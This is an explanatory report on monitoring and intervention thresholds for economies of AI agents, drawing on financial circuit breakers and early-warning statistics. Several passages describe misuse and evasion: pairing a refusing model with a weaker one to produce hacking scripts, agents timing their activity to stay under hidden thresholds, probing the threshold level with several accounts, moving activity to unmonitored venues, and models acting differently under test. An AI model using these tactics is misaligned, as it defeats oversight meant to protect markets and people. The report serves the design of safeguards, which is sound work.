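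A patchwork AGI would need agents with complementary skills, common standards for communicating, and low costs for finding and hiring one another. It would also need a way to divide up the work, which could be a coordinating program or the agents' own dealings. The network stays sparse if hiring stays expensive, but Tomašev and colleagues think it could grow faster than the safeguards around it if the cost falls close to zero. The standard that Meta is developing with Shopify and Walmart is meant to reduce this kind of cost for shopping.

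A better coordinating program could suddenly raise a network's abilities, or skills could accumulate too slowly for anyone to notice. Tomašev and colleagues would watch for groups that regularly solve tasks that no member could solve alone, new abilities that appear when agents start working together, and stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. People might also be part of the network, if agents set the goals and hired humans for narrow jobs.

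*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives evidence that a combination of models can be more dangerous than its parts. The researchers split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model solved the hard but innocent-looking pieces, and the weaker model did the rest. Together they produced harmful outputs such as hacking scripts far more often than either did alone. But a person who wanted the result devised the plan. To add to this danger, an economy of agents would have to arrive at a harmful combination without such a person, or make one much easier for such a person to find.

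The weakest step on this route is the jump from combining a few skills to general ability. Qi and colleagues' artificial economy did better than a single agent on financial questions but, on average, not in mathematics. Agents that work together misunderstand one another and pass on mistakes. Single models are also improving quickly. Breeden noted that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, compared with every seven in 2019. One company's model might become generally capable before a patchwork of agents does, and the usual tests would then apply to it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they are writing about future networks, not today's.

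Even a patchwork AGI would not itself be a catastrophe, since an ability does no harm until someone or something uses it, but it would make the other two routes more likely. A group of agents that can do any job makes people easier to replace, and one that can find flaws in software could break into a power grid that doesn't otherwise depend on agents.

### What has kept past failures small

Several things have stopped financial failures from turning into catastrophes, and most of them would still work in a market with agents. Central banks can create money and lend it to banks that are sound but short of cash, which prevents many fire sales. They can also buy assets that others are rushing to sell. In autumn 2022, UK pension funds had to sell government bonds in a hurry after an unpopular budget, and the Bank of England stopped the selling from spiralling by buying £19.3 billion of bonds.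 It had sold them all by the following January.

A comparison in the Bank's July 2026 report shows that speed matters. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many UK government bonds as insurers and pension funds had sold in 2022 before the Bank stepped in. The market coped, partly because of reforms since 2022 and partly because the sales took a month, compared with a week in 2022. The Bank's ordinary lending also helped keep the pressure brief.

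This is reassuring about the size of a failure but less so about its speed, because agents could compress a month of selling into an hour. In 2022 the Bank took five days after the budget to announce its purchases. Lending can also help a firm that can't pay its bills today, but not a hospital without power or a company whose agents have ordered the wrong medicines.

Cancelling trades also works best inside finance, where an exchange records every trade and can agree with its members on which ones to undo. A refund is harder once the recipient has spent the money. If the seaside hotel has to repay a traveller, it may already have spent the money on its laundry bill, and the laundry may have paid its drivers. The Bank's July report says that payments by agents raise new questions about who is liable and how to handle failed, disputed or reversed payments.

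Agents also control few critical functions so far. Seers (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, but that figure doesn't show what the agents are allowed to do. The Bank's July report found that trading firms used more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. An agent that only writes research notes can mislead a trader, but it can't sell the firm's bonds itself. In November, according to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

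The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that spillovers between markets had been "limited" since July and that the UK financial system had been resilient. Markets had faced higher energy prices, worries about government debt and repeated swings in expectations about AI companies' earnings. This is good evidence that the system can contain ordinary shocks, but none of these shocks came from a failure of AI agents, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the system could contain such a failure.

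In the same report, the Bank of England warns that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. It describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability and says that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. The CrowdStrike outage spread through shared technology of this kind.

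The limited role of agents is probably the strongest protection at present, but also the one most likely to disappear. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority says finance firms are moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop alongside any increase in the authority firms give their agents.

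## What is an intervention threshold, and how could its level be set?

Any safeguard meant to keep pace with agents' authority needs a rule for when it takes effect. The seaside town's limit on refundable bookings was one such rule.

An intervention threshold like this one requires five choices. The town has chosen an indicator (refundable rooms held by agents), a level (700), an action (sending further bookings to a human clerk) and who decides (the rule takes effect automatically, and the clerk then judges each booking). It has not chosen when to resume normal booking. If normal booking resumes as soon as the total drops back to 700, the next booking triggers the rule again, and the rule could switch on and off all afternoon. A lower restart level, such as 600, would prevent that.

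### Halting the whole stock market

US stock exchanges have the best-documented threshold of this kind, based on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading, for at least 15 minutes according to NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*. After 3:25 p.m., only a fall of 20% stops trading, and it does so for the rest of the day. The halts need no human decision, and trading restarts with auctions after the shorter ones.

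These levels came out of more than thirty years of corrections, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current rules permanent. The first version, from 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 or 400 points, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices rose but the levels didn't change, so by July 1996 the same falls amounted to only 4.5% and 7%. Regulators raised the levels in 1997, but that October the market crossed both in one day after falling about 7% in total, which the industry thought too small to justify a halt. The next version used falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. Those levels were too high to trigger a market-wide halt in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the market fell 9%. The current levels date from 2012.

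A threshold in fixed units had thus become nearly three times as sensitive in eight years without anyone changing it. An agent economy could grow much faster than the stock market did, so a million transactions an hour might indicate an emergency one year and be a low rate the next. US exchanges now have to review their rules whenever the market falls by more than 5%, and report to the SEC within six months of any halt.

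The 7% level first triggered a trading halt on 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March. The mechanism worked, stopping trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 types of option. The exchanges cancelled some 5,000 option trades that went through despite the halts. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

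The SEC judged the evidence inconclusive on whether the halts calmed the market. Three of the four came so soon after the opening that there was little earlier trading to compare with, and price swings usually shrink as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. The index fell further after every restart. On 16 March it fell by as much as 12.18%, just short of the second level.

The exchanges also considered other indicators, including the price of the E-mini futures at the centre of the Flash Crash, but kept the index because a temporary shortage of buyers can distort the price of any single product. However, the index's publisher calculated it at three separate sites with no fully independent backup, so the system of halts depended on one company's calculations. An agent economy would need an equally trusted index before it could set thresholds this way.

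### Stopping one firm

Halting a whole market is a clumsy response when one firm's software has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. The SEC later found that, while processing them, Knight's software sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

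Before the market opened that day, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the error. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In terms of the five choices, Knight had an indicator but had not set a level or an action for it.

The SEC charged Knight with violating Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to set limits in advance. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, look like duplicates, or exceed reasonable limits on price or size. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, even when customers send orders straight to the exchange. The equivalent for a shopping agent would be a spending limit that the bank controls and the agent cannot change.

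The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) requires firms to count how often an algorithm repeats a trading strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms also need a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders on every exchange. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, doesn't require a single button, but a single decision must be enough to trigger the cancellation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a similar power over their members' orders, for use when a member can't delete its own orders or has been suspended by a regulator.

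A kill function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. It would have stopped Knight's losses from growing, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. The firm also has to know which algorithm and client are behind each order. This is harder with agents that hire other agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping such an agent also requires tracking down all the work it has passed on.

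Neither set of rules contains numbers, because a limit that suits a small broker would be far too low for a large one. Firms choose their own levels. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists common failings. Some firms set limits that make no sense for their business or can't document why a limit is reasonable. Others raise a limit for a day and have no procedure for lowering it again. Some rely on separate controls and never check the total, so a customer can send far too many messages by spreading them over several connections.

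### Graduated breakers for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for agent economies in *Distributional AGI Safety*, with responses of increasing strength. The mildest would raise fees or limit request rates for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity in the system. The table compares their proposal with the existing rules.

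| Choice | US market-wide halts | Limits on trading firms | Proposed breakers for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Size, price and number of orders; repeated trades | Volatility, sudden growth in transactions between agents, hoarding of resources, rate at which new tools appear |
| Level | 7%, 13% and 20% | Each firm chooses | Not specified |
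| Action | Halt for 15 minutes or for the rest of the day | Reject the order, switch off the algorithm or cancel all orders | From higher fees to a full pause |
| Who decides | Automatic | Automatic for limits; the firm for the kill function | Automatic, followed by an investigation |
| Restart | When the time is up | When an employee allows it (for repeated trades) | When the investigation has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it |

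The restart rules differ the most. A halted stock market reopens after a set time, even if nobody understands why prices fell, while an agent economy under this proposal would stay at least partly closed until somebody understood the failure. Staying closed is safer if the fault is still present. But an investigation has no fixed length, and people who rely on the economy for food deliveries or wages can't wait indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to restart essential services after a fixed time and the rest after a diagnosis.

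The proposal also differs in keeping its levels secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a published level. European stock exchanges are likely to become more open about theirs. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) includes draft rules on how exchanges should calibrate circuit breakers and which settings they should publish.

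### What level do the costs imply?

The missing levels could come from a comparison of costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm (an intervention when no failure was under way), *M* the cost of missing a real failure, and *p* the probability that a failure is under way. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pM*. It is therefore better to halt when

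*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the economy should halt when *p* exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. This means halting even when there is a 99.8% chance that nothing is wrong.

To use this rule, someone has to turn the indicator into a probability of failure. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any given minute, or about one a week. Software reads the indicator once a minute. Normal readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them are between −1 and 1. During a failure, the whole curve shifts up by three.

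A reading of 1.5 is halfway between the two averages and is equally likely in either state, so it says nothing about which one the economy is in. Higher readings favour failure. A reading of *x* multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^(3*x* − 4.5), and the odds beforehand were 1 to 9,999. The cost rule calls for a halt at odds of 1 to 1,000, so the trip point solves

(1/9,999) × *e*^(3*x* − 4.5) = 1/1,000

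which gives *x* ≈ 2.27. About 1.2% of normal readings are higher than that. With 1,440 readings a day, this makes about 17 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in about 150 is genuine. A single reading also misses 23% of failures.

Under these assumptions, this level is better than every other, even though it looks like a terrible alarm. The last column adds the losses from false alarms and misses, counting the loss from one false alarm as 1.

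| Trip point | False alarms a day | Failures missed | Average cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 96 | 7% | 106 |
| 2.0 | 33 | 16% | 56 |
| 2.27 | 17 | 23% | 50 |
| 3.0 | 2 | 50% | 74 |
| No threshold | 0 | 100% | 144 |

The trip point is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and nobody has good figures for how bad or how likely failures are in an agent economy. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 1,000 times, the trip point rises to 3.04 and false alarms drop to fewer than two a day. The effect is the same if failures are ten times rarer, because only the product of a failure's severity and its odds matters.

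The rule is still useful for checking intuitions. Anyone who finds 17 halts a day intolerable is in effect saying that a false alarm is more than a thousandth as bad as a disaster. Stock exchanges seem to have agreed, because they halt trading only when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. A fall that large has happened during a trading day only 16 times since 1962, roughly once every four years.

The same reasoning supports graduated responses. Suppose a temporary fee does a tenth as much harm as a halt when nothing is wrong, and prevents half the damage when something is wrong. The policy with the lowest average loss then charges the fee at 1.73 and above, and halts only at 2.46 and above. False halts fall from 17 to 10 a day, and the average daily loss falls from 50 to 44. However, the fee is charged by mistake about 50 times a day, so it is worthwhile only if agents can cope with prices that keep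 changing.

### Adding up weak evidence

Applying the threshold to each reading separately discards a lot of evidence. Five readings of 2.2 in a row would be extraordinary in normal times, yet none of them reaches the threshold of 2.27. A failure that lasts several minutes raises every reading, so an alarm that adds the readings up can detect it.

The statistician E. S. Page published a method for doing this in 1954, known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM, as a way to notice when a factory's output had started to deteriorate. It keeps a running total *S*. Each minute it adds the new reading, subtracts half the expected shift (here 1.5) and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

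*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 1.5)

Normal readings are mostly below 1.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. During a failure, the total rises by 1.5 a minute on average. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total passes 3. Five readings of 2.2 take the total to 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.5, so the alarm sounds on the fifth. One stray reading of 2.5 would have stopped the economy under the earlier rule, but here it only raises the total to 1, and the next normal reading probably brings the total back to zero.

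The running total gives about one false alarm every five weeks instead of 17 a day. It detects half of failures within two minutes and 82% within three, taking 2.7 minutes on average. A rule based on single readings would need a trip point of 4.1 to give as few false alarms, and would then take more than seven minutes on average to detect a failure.

These figures assume that the random part of each reading is independent of the one before. In real markets busy minutes come in clusters, so the running total would count a single burst of news many times and raise more false alarms. The running total also needs an up-to-date estimate of what is normal, which the Dow's fixed point levels lacked. The shift of three standard deviations is also an assumption, and how well any indicator separates failures from ordinary busy days has to be tested against evidence.

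### When people are too slow

Losses can grow while a rule waits for more evidence. The rule with 17 false alarms a day detects a lasting failure after 1.3 minutes on average, while the running total takes about 2.7 minutes. If losses double every 30 seconds, they grow about sixfold in 1.3 minutes and about fortyfold in 2.7.

Human intervention adds a much longer delay. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to see the alert, work out what is happening, reach a person with authority and stop the agents. Losses that double every 30 seconds would double 20 times in those ten minutes, growing about a millionfold (2²⁰).

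To keep the final loss below a limit *L*, the alarm therefore has to sound when losses reach

*L* / 2^(*T*/*D*)

where *T* is the response time and *D* the time in which losses double. The table gives the trip point for a limit of $1 billion and a doubling time of 30 seconds.

| Response time | Losses when the alarm must sound |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $977 million |
| 1 minute | $250 million |
| 5 minutes | $977,000 |
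| 10 minutes | $954 |
| 15 minutes | 93 cents |

An alarm at $954 is useless because agents in a large economy would constantly lose that much through ordinary mistakes. If only losses above $1 million stand out from normal ones, the loss doubles about ten times between becoming noticeable and reaching the limit, which leaves five minutes for the whole response. A team that needs ten minutes can't decide to halt in time, however good its judgement is.

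Software can halt the agents within a second. Losses no longer double during a halt, so people then have time to decide when to restart. The European limit on repeated trades already works this way. The five-second pause in E-mini trading during the Flash Crash was only partly similar, because both the halt and the restart were automatic. The European Commission also requires trading firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of an event. This helps people act sooner, but they still have to read and understand the alert.

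The millionfold figure is a worst case, because losses stop doubling when the agents run out of money or other people refuse to trade with them. Automatic halts matter most when losses compound, but some failures grow steadily. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its software ran, so a ten-minute delay would have cost about $100 million, and a person with a kill function could have prevented most of the damage.

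Slowing the agents down gives people more time to intervene. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. If a delay stretched the doubling time from 30 seconds to five minutes, losses would only quadruple in ten minutes, and an alarm at $250 million would be early enough for people to act on. They also suggest a clearance period in which people can undo transactions before they become final. Either measure gives up some of the speed that makes agents useful every day, whereas a halt disrupts their work only when it happens.

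People can also become the bottleneck after a halt. If each of the 17 daily false alarms takes half an hour to investigate, they fill one person's working day. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. That maximum is itself an intervention threshold, with the reviewers' workload as its indicator.

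### One agent, one market or the whole system

A threshold can apply to one agent, to one market or to the whole economy. A limit on one agent is the easiest to enforce because the agent's owner or bank can do so alone, but it controls the total only if someone also limits the number of agents. In the seaside town, a cap of one refundable room per agent would keep 600 agents below the level of 700 rooms. If another 200 travellers arrived, the agents could hold 800 rooms without any of them breaking the cap.

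The threshold for pausing one agent can also be much lower than for halting the whole economy. Suppose mistakenly pausing one agent does a thousandth as much harm as mistakenly halting the economy. Suppose also that failing to stop a faulty agent does a tenth as much harm as missing a general failure, because the fault could spread. Under the cost rule, the probability needed to justify intervening then drops from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

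Stock exchanges combine thresholds for single shares with thresholds for the whole market. Trading in a share pauses if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes, according to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Market-wide halts depend on the fall from the previous day's close, so they can also catch a slower decline. In March 2020, very few single-share pauses came before the market-wide halts, according to the SEC. The pauses alone would therefore have given little warning that the whole market was about to stop.

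Neither kind of threshold can replace the other, because each can miss disturbances that the other detects. Consider a system of 100 markets, each with the indicator described above, and a system-wide indicator that averages them. If the markets' normal swings are independent, the average has a standard deviation one tenth that of a single market's indicator. A failure that moves one market's indicator by three standard deviations then moves the average by only three tenths of its own standard deviation, too little to stand out from normal variation. A disturbance that moves all 100 indicators by half a standard deviation is too small to stand out in any one market, but it moves the average by five of its own standard deviations.

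That advantage shrinks if the markets normally move together. The formula for averaging agents' errors also applies here, and with a correlation of 0.2 between markets, the same disturbance moves the average by only 1.1 times its normal variation. Agents that share a model would make their markets move together more, which would make a system-wide failure harder to distinguish from normal variation.

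The more organizations a threshold covers, the harder it is to find someone who can enforce it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. A company that runs all the agents in a system can stop them itself. If several organizations share a marketplace, its operator can monitor all the agents and pause them, if the members have agreed to this. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so cloud companies, model providers and payment firms would have to act together to halt the whole system. They would need to agree before the failure began on which indicator to watch, what level triggers a halt and when agents may restart, because ten minutes of negotiation would take as long as the slow human response in the example.

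## Would the warning come in time?

The trip points in the examples above rely on an indicator that jumps once a failure has begun, which leaves people a few minutes at best to act. A sign that appeared while the economy was still working normally would give them much more time. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, a concept from ecology and climate science. A system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small shocks.

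### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a level of stress beyond which a system shifts abruptly to another state. A clear lake can turn murky when too much fertilizer washes in, and it may stay murky even after the inflow drops back. As a system nears its tipping point, the forces that return it to normal after a disturbance weaken, so the effects of each disturbance last longer and overlap with those of the next.

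Let *x*ₜ be the distance of some reading from its normal value in minute *t*. In the simplest model,

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *φx*ₜ + *e*ₜ

where *φ* is the persistence, the share of a disturbance that remains a minute later, and *e*ₜ is a new random shock. If the shocks have a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), the variance *V* of the readings must satisfy *V* = *φ*²*V* + 1, which gives

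*V* = 1 / (1 − *φ*²)

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation in their review of the field, *Tipping points and cascading transitions*. Raising the persistence from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the variance by 7.7.

| Persistence | Minutes until half of a shock has faded | Variance | Unrelated readings that 500 minutes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 | 110 |
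| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 | 5 |

The last column shows why slowing down is hard to measure when it matters most. Persistent readings largely repeat one another. At a persistence of 0.95, 500 readings give an estimate of the variance only as precise as 26 unrelated readings would. Collecting 500 readings at one a minute takes more than eight hours, whereas the worst of the Flash Crash took 13 minutes.

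The selling loop described earlier follows this equation if each round of selling takes a minute. The reading is the price change in that minute, and the persistence is the feedback gain. In principle, price changes would take longer to die out as the gain rose, which would reveal the rise before the gain reached one. *Human Values Matter* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated society of language-model agents. It uses the similarity between successive readings to test whether the values given to the agents move the society towards a tipping point.

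### How often the signal is wrong

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured the error rates on three records: a simulated animal population under growing stress, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters pushed towards a crash, and the end of an ice age recorded in Antarctic ice. They fitted two models to each record, one stable and one approaching a tipping point, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. They then tested how well rising variance distinguished the two sets of artificial records, and compared it with a second method, which directly compares how well the two models fit.

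| Record | Number of readings | Crashes detected if 5% of alarms in stable systems are acceptable: variance | Same: model comparison | False alarms if 90% of crashes must be detected: variance | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice age | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice age, rising variance was useless as a warning because it set off an alarm about as often in stable systems as in doomed ones. This happened even though the test conditions were favourable, with artificial records generated by models that matched the theory's assumptions. An agent economy would produce far more than 121 readings, which should help a method that compares models, but someone must first write a reasonable model of how the economy approaches failure.

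Checking a warning signal against famous past collapses makes it look more reliable than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in unchanging conditions, so no tipping point was approaching, and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and persistence shortly before extinction, because a population that dies out by chance must first have a run of losses, which looks like slow recovery. Someone who studied only the collapses would conclude that the signal had worked.

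Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never reach a tipping point. The signals did not give beekeepers usable warnings either, according to *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies.

*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) proposes a stricter test. As stress increases towards a tipping point, the variance follows a curve that gets steeper in a characteristic way. The method gives a warning only when that curve fits the data better than a straight line, and then estimates where the tipping point lies. For AI agents, the measure of stress could be their share of a market.

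### What markets did before they crashed

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, looked for both signs in three US and two European share indices. Variance rose consistently before the crashes, but persistence did not. In 115 years of the Dow Jones index, they found 16 periods of strongly rising variance. Nine came before known crises, including the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and the other seven were not followed by a known crisis.

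Their explanation is that the shocks grew. If the shocks have a variance of *σ*² instead of 1, the variance of the readings is *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²), so doubling the size of the shocks quadruples it even if recovery is as fast as ever. On this account, the markets were not close to a tipping point, but the shocks kept growing until one was large enough to cause a crash. Trading may also hide any slowing of recovery, because a price that recovers slowly is predictable, and traders who profit from the pattern tend to remove it.

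The signals caught every known crisis, but their timing was poor. The signal for the crash of March 2000 began in December 1995. One of the two signals credited to the crash of October 1929 had ended by May 1927, and a stricter judge would call it a false alarm. Rising variance in an agent economy could justify closer watching or larger reserves, but hardly a halt, given the harm a false alarm would do.

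### Failures that come without a signal

Fang and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can tip: conditions drift slowly past a limit, a chance shock pushes the system past it, or conditions change faster than the system can adjust. Critical slowing down is a warning sign only for slow drift.

A ball in a valley rolls back slowly after a small jolt if the sides are gentle. Its speed therefore indicates how steep the sides are, but not how large the next jolt will be. Similarly, the computers that crashed in July 2024 had been working normally until CrowdStrike's defective file arrived. In the circle of six agents that each owe the next three, years of single failures would look reassuring until two neighbours failed together and brought down the rest.

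Rapid change is a particular worry with software because a company could switch on the same trading feature for all its users overnight. That could double the agents' share of a market before anyone had collected enough readings, and in the selling loop, doubling the share was enough to raise the gain from 0.5 to one. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in non-biological systems the strength of the signal depends partly on how fast the transition happens.

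A market that depends on another can also give a false warning. In the models that Fang and colleagues review, a system far from its own limit can show rising variance and persistence because it is absorbing swings from an unstable neighbour. For example, hotel bookings might look unstable when the problem is among the airlines' agents.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that if a single irreversible action does the damage, the chance of disaster is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention. However, the proof assumes that no review can intercept the action, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The assumption fails for large payments if a bank holds them for an hour before releasing them, since a review could stop them in that time. The result still applies to any action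 that an agent can take immediately and nobody can reverse.

### Four indicators for an agent economy

Monitors could watch other signals besides fluctuations. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking how fast agents transact, who controls resources and how the network of dealings changes. The correlation between agents' actions is also worth tracking, because shared models and price loops can make agents act alike.

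| Indicator | Failure it could catch | Harmless event that looks the same | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions between agents per minute | Agents reselling to one another, or an order stuck in a loop | A holiday sale, or the launch of a popular agent | Payment companies and marketplaces, each for its own traffic |
| Concentration of a resource | Hoarding by one owner, or a price war with one survivor | A better supplier winning customers | Marketplaces know the accounts; banks may know the owners |
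| Correlation between actions | Herding, or a flaw in a shared model | Sensible reactions to real news, such as a storm warning | Brokers and model providers, each for its own clients |
| Shape of the network | Contagion through a hub that many agents rely on | A new directory or standard that reroutes business | Each firm knows its direct partners; nobody has the whole map |

The transaction rate is more useful when combined with data on whether buyers keep what they buy. During one stretch of the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders traded roughly 135 contracts for each one they kept, whereas shoppers in a holiday sale keep nearly everything they buy. But a payment company sees only the payment and may not know whether the buyer has already resold the item.

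A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, giving 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms. Fake identities can make a concentrated market look competitive on this measure. In the used-car market, one crook ran nine of the twelve sellers. If all twelve had equal shares, the monitor would get 0.08 by counting accounts and 0.58 by counting owners. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require every agent to have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Even with perfect identification, the measure would have missed the hoarding in the seaside town, because 500 agents with separate owners held two rooms each, which gives 0.002.

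Correlation deserves attention because language-model agents seem prone to following one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, some songs pulled far ahead regardless of their appeal. The agents herded far more than people generally do, and their cascades corrected themselves less. Kohli's method of adding up trades without pooling client data could supply the figures on correlation.

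This indicator detects only rules that agents have already acted on. A million agents that will all sell after a 15% loss can look entirely independent until the loss occurs. A supervisor could look at the agents' design instead. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) lists features that a supervisor could record in advance, including the diversity of models and data, dependence on common suppliers, and how far agents respond to the same signals on the same timescale.

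Changes in the network might give earlier warning. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* builds on evidence that particular changes in a financial network's structure precede abrupt shifts. Firms may not need to reveal all their dealings to detect such changes. *Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions from Minimally Shared* (2026) proposes a design in which each firm analyses its own records and shares only a compressed summary. The combined summaries help trace a disruption back up the supply chain. A monitor also needs to know the size of the agents' reserves, because a circle of debts that is dangerous when reserves are small is safe if every agent has large ones.

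### When agents adapt to the alarm

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to spread out their bursts of transactions to stay just below a threshold.

Warnings can become much less reliable even if agents hide only part of their activity. In the earlier example, a failure raised the indicator by three standard deviations. Suppose agents move half of the extra transactions to an unmonitored marketplace, so the indicator rises by only 1.5. The rule based on single readings then detects a failure on 22% of readings instead of 77%, with as many false alarms as before. The running total does even worse. It subtracts 1.5 from every reading, so it no longer climbs steadily during a failure and takes about 17 minutes to sound the alarm instead of 2.7.

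If halted agents lose business and owners copy the profitable ones, the agents that survive will be those that happen not to trip the alarm, even if nobody intends this.

Keeping the threshold secret helps only for a while, because an owner with several accounts can run each at a different speed and see which ones the operator slows down. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1,000 transactions a minute, ten trials that each halve the remaining range locate it to within about one transaction a minute. Tomašev and colleagues want the conditions that trigger intervention to change as well as stay hidden, so that what an owner learns soon becomes of little use.

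Sometimes an alarm is meant to change agents' behavior. An agent that sells slowly to stay under a sales limit is no longer flooding the market. Goodhart's law is a bigger problem when the indicator is only a symptom of the risk. For example, an agent might disguise its messages so that a network looks less concentrated, without reducing the underlying dependence.

### Rehearsing a failure

Stress exercises can test for weaknesses that no indicator has yet picked up, including vulnerability to sudden shocks. The Bank of England has tried this with firms run by people in its system-wide exploratory scenario. Breeden describes such exercises as multi-round simulations of how market participants behave as they learn of one another's actions.

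For example, three funds might each plan to raise cash in a crisis by selling $10 billion of bonds to the same dealers, who can buy only $15 billion in total. A test of one fund at a time would pass all three, because each plan works on its own. When the organizers combine the answers, they find that half of the sales would fail. In the next round, the funds have to say what they would do instead, which may reveal that they are all counting on loans from the same bank.

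With agents, the organizers could run copies of the software instead of asking its owners what they would do. Breeden raises the possibility of a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulated copy in which participants interact. Project Logos is a much smaller step in that direction. A useful twin would need current data on who owns and owes what, and it would go out of date whenever a provider updated its model. Breeden also points to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

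Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If a shock brings down the whole system once in 1,000 attempts, as happened in Watts's simulation, there is a 37% chance of seeing no collapse in 1,000 runs. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Repeated runs would also help in choosing indicators. Because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong, they avoid the bias that Boettiger and Hastings found in studies of past collapses. An operator could see which readings rose before the simulated failures and how often the same readings rose without a failure following. Whether the resulting warning levels would suit a real market depends on how closely the simulation matches it. Nagaraj and Lee, whose figures are only illustrative, call calibration to data from real deployments and markets the central open problem.

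## Why might stepping in fail or make matters worse?

A correct warning is useful only if the response does more good than harm. Selling has sometimes sped up after trading halts, and one attempted repair made the failure several times larger.

### The rush to beat a halt

Suppose agents in the seaside town hold 650 refundable rooms, and everyone knows that at 700 all further bookings will go through a slow human clerk. Agents that would have booked next week now have a reason to book today, so the rule helps push the total to 700.

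*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders who expect a trading halt bring their trades forward, which can make prices swing more. Financial economists call this the magnet effect.

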